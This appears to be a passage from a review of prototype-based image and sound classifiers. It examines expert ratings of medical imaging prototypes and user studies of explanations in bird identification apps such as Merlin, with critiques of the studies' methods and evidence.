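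The 17 of 18 result for healthy patterns is also limited evidence. Almost any block from a healthy brain, even one picked at random, should be free of visible disease. Agreement about the Alzheimer's prototypes is more informative, because the radiologists had to see something abnormal. But De Santi and colleagues describe no comparison with random blocks for either group.

The two radiologists agreed well, with intraclass correlations between 0.76 and 0.85 for the three statements. This measure compares real differences between items with the noise and disagreement in the ratings, and 1 would be perfect. Agreement was far better than in the studies of control systems and network components. Both radiologists came from the same hospital department as two of the paper's authors, so they may share training and habits, or be those authors.

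The written comments are perhaps the most useful result. Both radiologists noticed that one prototype for a healthy brain contained enlarged ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), a sign of Alzheimer's, which is a specific fault that an engineer could investigate. They saw little or nothing wrong in two Alzheimer's prototypes. De Santi and colleagues point out that the model could be mistaken or could have found a pattern that people cannot see, but a rating alone can't show which is true.

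The researchers then removed the prototypes with incoherent patterns. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the two classes, stayed at 82 per cent. The counts imply that they removed only four prototypes, one from each of four versions. The model could therefore do without a few doubtful prototypes. But removing four approved ones might have made just as little difference, so the result does not show that expert approval is a good guide to which prototypes matter.

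### Fractures

Of the four studies, only the spine study had experts rate prototypes next to the image the prototypes were supposed to explain. For each test image with a grade 2 or 3 fracture, the radiologists saw the three closest prototypes. They said whether each prototype was relevant to the grade and whether its highlighted region looked like the one in the test image.

Both radiologists found the prototypes relevant. The results were better for the more severe grade, and the radiologists disagreed more about the milder one, as doctors often do when grading such fractures. The researchers counted an image as a success if at least two of its three prototypes got a yes. This rule can inflate a model's success rate. If each prototype had an independent 70 per cent chance of a yes, 78 per cent of images would pass.

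Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net's prototypes for ankle and hip fractures with the medical literature, supported by a trauma surgeon's knowledge. They reported no expert ratings. A radiologist separately checked the labels of 331 hip studies.

The ankle comparison used a clear standard, the Weber classification, which divides fractures of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, into three types. The most frequent prototype consistently located these fractures and responded most strongly to type B, the most common type, although the training labels did not distinguish between types. Some prototypes with lower weights showed soft tissue of no apparent medical relevance. In the hip model, the most important fracture prototype was at the joint, while the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that this prototype may have detected signs of worn bone, which would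 make a fracture more likely but is not itself a fracture.

Another fault of the hip model, which takes some knowledge of hospitals to explain, was that 20 of its 42 prototypes for fracture responded only to a particular X-ray view. Staff take that view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and immobile patients often have a broken hip. The model had learned to recognise the circumstances in which the X-ray was taken. When the researchers disabled these prototypes, the model no longer found any evidence of a fracture in about half of the images with that view.

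Bird photographs could contain the same kind of shortcut. Ringers often photograph difficult warblers in the hand, so a model might learn to associate fingers with marsh warblers. An ornithologist who knows why ringers take such pictures could probably explain a prototype that shows fingers.

Nauta and colleagues measured how disabling prototypes affected a skin cancer model. Half of the pictures of harmless lesions in their dataset included a coloured sticker, and none of the pictures of cancers did. Pasting a sticker into pictures of cancers cut the share that the model recognised from 67 to 9 per cent. After the researchers disabled the 43 prototypes related to stickers, the model recognised 66 per cent of the altered pictures. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than any of the ratings, because the model improved on a task. However, the researchers already knew about the stickers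 and used outlines of them to find the prototypes, so the experiment does not show how many of those prototypes an expert would have found by looking.

### What carries over to birds

The methods of these studies transfer to bird classifiers more easily than the scores do. Ornithologists could rate prototypes on the same scales, write comments as the radiologists did, and review the material in a familiar form, which for bird calls means hearing it as well as seeing it. Their comments could reveal faults such as a prototype that mixes the calls of two species.

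The medical rating questions would need to change for birders, because doctors and birders use different kinds of criteria. None of them covered what a prototype helps to rule out. A prototype showing a plain brown back is representative of a marsh warbler, for example, but doesn't help separate it from a reed warbler. This omission matters more for telling similar warblers apart than for telling a brain with Alzheimer's from a healthy one.

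Medicine also has more settled standards for some of these tasks. The Weber types give experts a shared vocabulary, and De Santi and colleagues aligned every brain to a common atlas, so "location" meant the same thing in each scan. Birds face in any direction, and many warbler marks have frequent exceptions. The radiologists' disagreement over milder spine fractures is probably a better guide to how far experts would agree on warblers than the high agreement on brain scans. Ornithologists, however, can sometimes settle an argument with measurements or DNA.

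A doctor who accepts a wrong answer because the prototype looks convincing may miss a cancer, so it can be worth spending several minutes on an explanation. Most wrong bird records do less harm, so a birder will tolerate less extra work. The lower stakes also make a controlled study easier to run, since showing an ornithologist false labels puts no patient at risk.

The number of classes is the largest practical difference. The last column assumes that an expert spends 20 seconds on each prototype.

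| Model | Classes | Prototypes | Time for one expert to rate all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPNet3D, all five versions | 2 | 35 | 12 minutes |
| ProtoECGNet | 71 | 1,037 | 6 hours |
| ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 | 200 | 2,000 | 11 hours |
| AudioProtoPNet, five per species | 9,734 | 48,670 | 270 hours |

Random sampling would reduce the time required but not the knowledge. Fifty prototypes drawn from all of AudioProtoPNet would represent about 50 species from around the world, and few ornithologists could judge them all. A cardiologist's training, by contrast, covers most of the 71 heart labels. A first study would do better to focus on one region, such as the Sierra Nevada, and recruit people who know its birds by ear.

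## What birders do with explanations from identification tools

Many birders use phone apps that name a bird from a photograph or a recording, so they already check a computer's answers. Some researchers have therefore started by asking people who use such tools what explanations they would want. Most of the resulting evidence is stated preference, meaning what people said they liked or would do. Only a few experiments measured whether an explanation made anyone better at naming birds.

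### Twenty users of the Merlin app

Merlin is an identification app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. A user uploads a photo or recording, optionally with the place and season, and gets a list of the best-matching species with example pictures and sounds.

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 Merlin users by video for about an hour each. (Kim had also led HIVE, the experiment with lay participants.) They recruited through birding and conservation forums, university workspaces and Twitter, and selected people who differed in their knowledge of birds and of AI.

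| Birding background | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing about birds or had recently started | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| A few years, or could name most local birds | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| More than a few years, or worked with birds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The groups reflect what people said about themselves, not the results of an identification test.

Before they saw any explanations, participants described what they found missing in the app. Eight wanted to know how confident it was in its answer. One wanted it to mark which part of a recording belonged to which species, because several birds often sing at once. Three wanted to know what kind of sound it had recognised, such as a song or an alarm call. Some had already tested the app themselves, for example by imitating a bird or by removing the location from a photograph to see whether the answer changed.

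These requests are useful evidence because they came before the researchers had suggested any particular explanation. The most common request was for a confidence figure, which a prototype would not provide.

### What they wanted explanations for

Kim and colleagues then showed the participants four kinds of explanation. Fourteen people said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Three, all with high AI knowledge, wanted to send corrections to the developers. Each count includes only the people who raised that use in conversation, so others might have agreed if asked directly.

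Learning, checking the model and finding faults are three of the four uses listed at the start of this report. Four participants also wanted to learn how to give the app better input, which is not on that list. One already chose side-on photographs and adjusted the brightness before uploading them. Another wanted an explanation to show how to change a photograph so that the app could interpret it better.

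All six people in the group with middling experience mentioned an interest in learning, as did four of the seven in each of the other groups, so interest did not fall steadily with experience. Kim and colleagues say that even participants who knew a lot about birds expected to learn faster with explanations, but the person they cite for this is in the least experienced group in their table.

Participants realised that the app might use different features than an expert would. Most were not worried, and one thought the app might draw attention to marks that people had overlooked. But a feature that works for a classifier may be of little use in the field if it depends on a texture too fine to see through binoculars.

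### Four kinds of explanation

The interviewers used three real answers from Merlin. One correctly identified an evening grosbeak. In another, the app had called a marsh wren a house wren, a mistake that experienced birders also make. The third wrongly reported a ruby-throated hummingbird, which no person would have suggested.

The explanations were mock-ups. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew what each kind of explanation might look like and told participants that the mock-ups did not show how the app really worked.

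| Explanation | What it showed | What people valued it for | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colour over the regions that mattered | Seeing how the app had made a mistake | Covered most of the bird; gave no reason why a region mattered |
| Examples | Similar photographs from the training set | Comparing the birds themselves before trusting the answer | Did not point to any feature |
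| Concepts | Features such as "long beak", each with a number | Checking the answer one feature at a time; learning | Vague terms; confusing numbers |
| Prototypes | Boxes matching parts of the photograph to parts of known birds | Learning marks; checking the answer; understanding the app | Clutter; unclear or uninteresting parts |

Knowledge of birds affected how people used even the least popular kinds of explanation. An experienced birder saw that the heat map for the misidentified marsh wren did not highlight the white eyebrow, which house wrens lack. The heat map helped this person only because they already knew which mark it should have highlighted. The same participant doubted that example photographs would help beginners with difficult species, since a beginner might not notice the small differences.

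The four people who found the concepts too general were all in the middle and experienced groups. They wanted birders' terms, such as "rump" and "wingbar", instead of "white body". Others found the list of numbers overwhelming however it was worded.

Fourteen of the 20 participants picked prototypes as their favourite explanation format: four of the seven beginners, five of the six in the middle group and five of the seven experienced birders. The groups are too small to show whether experience makes any difference, but there is no sign that experienced birders disliked the format.

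Participants said matching parts was close to how they thought about birds or taught one another. They also liked having the boxes on their own photograph, which let them compare parts without technical vocabulary. Six mentioned using prototypes to learn new birds, while only two mentioned using them to spot the app's mistakes.

### Objections to prototypes

Kim and colleagues describe most complaints about the prototypes as minor. Five people found the display cluttered or hard to see, and one suggested showing a single match at a time. Three found some prototypes ambiguous. One of them had to study both patches to work out what they were supposed to have in common, and another proposed adding a description in words.

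Three people objected that some prototypes showed uninteresting parts, such as feet. "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet," one said. This complaint is more serious than the others because a better display would not fix it.

Kim and colleagues propose a design for Merlin that responds to these complaints. The user would see boxes on the photograph and could tap one to see the matching prototype with a short caption, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Birders and experts would help choose the prototypes, leaving out feet and duplicates.

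This would probably suit learners, but it could make the explanation less faithful. Suppose a species scores 6.0, of which 1.5 comes from a foot prototype. If the app hides the foot, the user sees the reasons for only three-quarters of the score. The developers could instead remove the prototype from the model and check whether accuracy falls. Captions carry a similar risk, because "white stripes" could be wrong if the prototype responds to any sharp contrast on the wing.

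Some participants raised doubts about explanations in general. Two who knew about explanation methods asked whether these explanations would reflect how the app reached its answer. Another feared that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would teach beginners something false. An experienced birder pointed out that users might then confirm the wrong identification and their records could end up in the data used to improve the app.

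### From mock-ups to real prototypes

The 14 people who preferred prototypes judged the format from examples the researchers had designed. Trained models often produce less convincing matches, as Davoodi and colleagues found with lay participants. One Merlin user said they would trust an answer less if the matched parts did not look alike.

The interviewers also used hypothetical questions to study trust. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, lists two of them. In one, they asked whether the participant would recommend Merlin to a vet who needed to know a sick bird's species before treating it. In the other, they asked the participant to imagine a game show with money at stake, where they could consult only one source, such as Merlin, a field guide or the internet. Answers to such questions can show what people think they would do, but nobody in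 the interviews had to identify a bird with and without an explanation.

### Sliders, labels and editable birds

One possible response to the complaints about clutter is to let users control how much they see. *Interactivity x Explainability* tested this with 24 people, six for each combination of high or low bird expertise and high or low machine-learning expertise. Participants rated their own knowledge, as in the Merlin study.

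Each participant tried heat maps, concepts and prototypes in four versions, all of them mock-ups:

- a fixed picture
- a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation by importance
- labels that appeared when the user pointed at a part of the bird, or a dot showing where a listed concept was
- menus for changing six parts of the bird, after which the explanation and the predicted species could change too

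Participants had about two minutes with each explanation. They then used it to name the most and least important parts of the bird.

Participants preferred the labels to both the fixed picture and the menus, and ranked them above the fixed picture for learning about a new species. These differences were statistically significant. The labels made it easier to connect the explanation to the photograph, and even one participant who knew a lot about birds found them a quick way to identify the parts. Twelve people said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming.

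The six menus had two options each, giving 64 possible birds, and changing one part could alter the whole explanation. Twelve participants found this confusing, but 20 said it was useful for understanding how the model worked in general. Most handled the complexity by changing one part and restoring it before trying the next, which they did in 61 of 72 trials.

The study gives no separate ratings or rankings for people with high bird expertise, so it doesn't show whether expertise changed which version people preferred. It compares people by background only on whether they found the menus confusing. Five of the six people with low expertise in both birds and machine learning did, compared with seven of the other 18. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). Even if the difference is real, it could come from unfamiliarity with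 birds, with machine learning or with both.

Some comments suggest that knowing about birds may help people use the menus. The three people quoted as struggling with the menus all had low bird expertise, while three who described how the menus helped had high expertise. Someone who knows birds may find it easier to predict how a different wing colour should change the answer. But the researchers chose these comments to illustrate their themes, so the pattern may not hold across all participants.

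All these results describe how people felt about the explanations. The study reports no figures for how accurately participants picked out the important parts, and it did not test whether they could identify more birds afterwards.

### Beginners in the Delft project

In the master's thesis *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, written at Delft University of Technology, Zeng (2021) set out to design an app that would teach beginners about birds while they labelled the regions a classifier had used. The labels would help developers explain the classifier in words.

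In an online survey of 49 people interested in birds, two-thirds of the beginners who answered the question relied mainly on bird apps to learn identification, compared with 29 per cent of intermediate birders and none of the more advanced ones. Many beginners and intermediates were unsure whether the app's answers were right. So the people most likely to learn from an explanation are among those least able to notice when it supports a wrong name.

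Zeng then showed three mock-ups to six birders: three beginners, two intermediates and one with advanced or expert knowledge. One mock-up marked features on the photograph and described them. Another compared two candidate species and marked the differences. The third offered many photographs, which users could filter by angle and posture.

Participants ranked three goals: learning about birds, knowing whether the answer was right (justification) and knowing how the computer had reached it (transparency). Three of the five beginners and intermediates put learning first. According to the thesis's abstract, users did not care much about justification or transparency, but the full results are less clear. The group cared more about justification than transparency, and one person considered justification the most important goal. Two of the three who put learning first also said that knowing what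 the bird was mattered most, so they may not have separated learning from getting the right name. Zeng acknowledges that the ranking question confused people.

The six birders rated the mock-up with marked features on a five-point scale. Their scores, from the thesis's appendix, are below.

| Statement | Five beginners and intermediates | Advanced birder | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes me more certain whether the answer is right | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
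| It enables me to learn more about birds | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

People who said they wanted to learn thought this explanation helped them judge the answer more than it helped them learn. Several also wanted information about habitat and behaviour. One intermediate birder, however, said it showed which parts of a bird to look at.

The advanced birder, who had a master's degree in ecology, said the marked features would help only to rule out obvious mistakes, such as the app taking one body part for another. Subtle differences in colour and pattern remained hard to judge. This is one person's opinion of a mock-up, but the weakness would matter when identifying warblers that look alike.

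An intermediate birder used the same mock-up to investigate the app. They had recognised the bird in the photograph, a red-billed blue magpie, as some kind of blue magpie, and were puzzled that the list of answers also included a pied starling and a red-wattled lapwing. From the marked features, they guessed that the app matched separate parts and ignored the overall impression of the bird. A beginner who did not know how different the three birds look would have had no reason to question the list.

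Three participants said the comparison of two species was useful for learning to tell birds apart. ProtoPNet's usual explanation leaves this comparison to the user.

### Measured learning

Zeng also tested whether people learn to identify birds by labelling the image regions a classifier relied on. Zeng showed sixteen people recruited online the main differences between the American goldfinch and the lesser goldfinch, then asked them to name the species in ten photographs. Next, they labelled the body parts and colours inside boxes drawn around these regions, and named the species in ten more photographs.

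| | Before labelling | After labelling | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications out of 10 | 6.63 | 7.56 | 0.15 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.19 | 0.39 |

Neither change was statistically significant. Guessing between two species would give an average of 5, so participants began only a little above chance and still made many mistakes at the end.

Even a significant improvement would have been hard to interpret, because there was no comparison group. People may do better on the second set just from practice. The classifier was about equally confident on the two sets, but photographs that are equally hard for a classifier may not be equally hard for a person. A second group, given boxes around random parts of the bird, would have shown whether the classifier's choice of regions mattered.

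The participants labelled body parts correctly more than 92 per cent of the time on average. This accuracy was useful to the developers, but someone can label a wing correctly without learning which species has that wing.

In a final trial with three novices, one said that repeating the labelling had helped her memorise the names of body parts. Two found the app engaging, while the third said the amount of detail made her anxious. Zeng did not test their identification skills, so the learning benefit is again self-reported.

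Kim and colleagues cite two other experiments, by Goyal and colleagues and by Pazzani and colleagues, in which explanations measurably helped people who were not bird experts learn to distinguish species. The participants were graduate students in machine learning in one and undergraduates on psychology, cognitive science or linguistics courses in the other. Both tasks were fairly easy, with only two species to choose from. The results support the Merlin users' belief that explanations can teach, at least for beginners. Experienced birders already know the obvious marks, so testing them would require a harder task, with several similar species and birds in different plumages.

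### Naming birds from descriptions

Merlin users disagreed about how technical an explanation should be. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations*) presents a way to adapt descriptions to their reader. In that study, people sorted 20 birds into species using only generated descriptions.

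One program, the speaker, describes an image with a short list of features that are present or absent. Another, the listener, sees only the description and guesses which species the classifier chose. During training, the method ranks possible descriptions by a score:

score = fidelity + α × chance that the listener picks the classifier's answer

Fidelity is the share of the description's statements that are true of the image. True statements about absent features can count for less. The setting α controls how much the listener's success matters. In this invented example, the listener chooses among 20 species, and the last description includes a red crown that is typical of the species but missing from this bird.

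| Description | Fidelity | Listener's chance | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bill, has wings | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Yellow breast, black wings | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 3.10 |
| Yellow breast, red crown | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 3.20 |

When α is 0, a useless description ranks equal to an informative one. When α is 1, the informative and true description ranks highest. When α is 3, the partly false description ranks highest because it leads the listener to the intended species more reliably.

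The speaker then learns to produce the higher-scoring descriptions, and the listener learns from them. The researchers simulated listeners with different interests and levels of technical knowledge. In principle, the speaker could call the same mark a "white eyebrow" for a beginner and a "supercilium", the technical term, for an experienced birder.

Teneggi and colleagues report that people also classified images better with descriptions produced this way. This does not show that anyone learned to identify birds, because participants did not have to remember the marks without the description.

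The word "fidelity" can also mislead, because here it means that a description is true of the image. A description can correctly say that a bird has black wings even if the classifier relied on its bill. The listener's task is to recover the classifier's answer, so a description of a misidentified bird succeeds when it leads the listener to the same wrong species.
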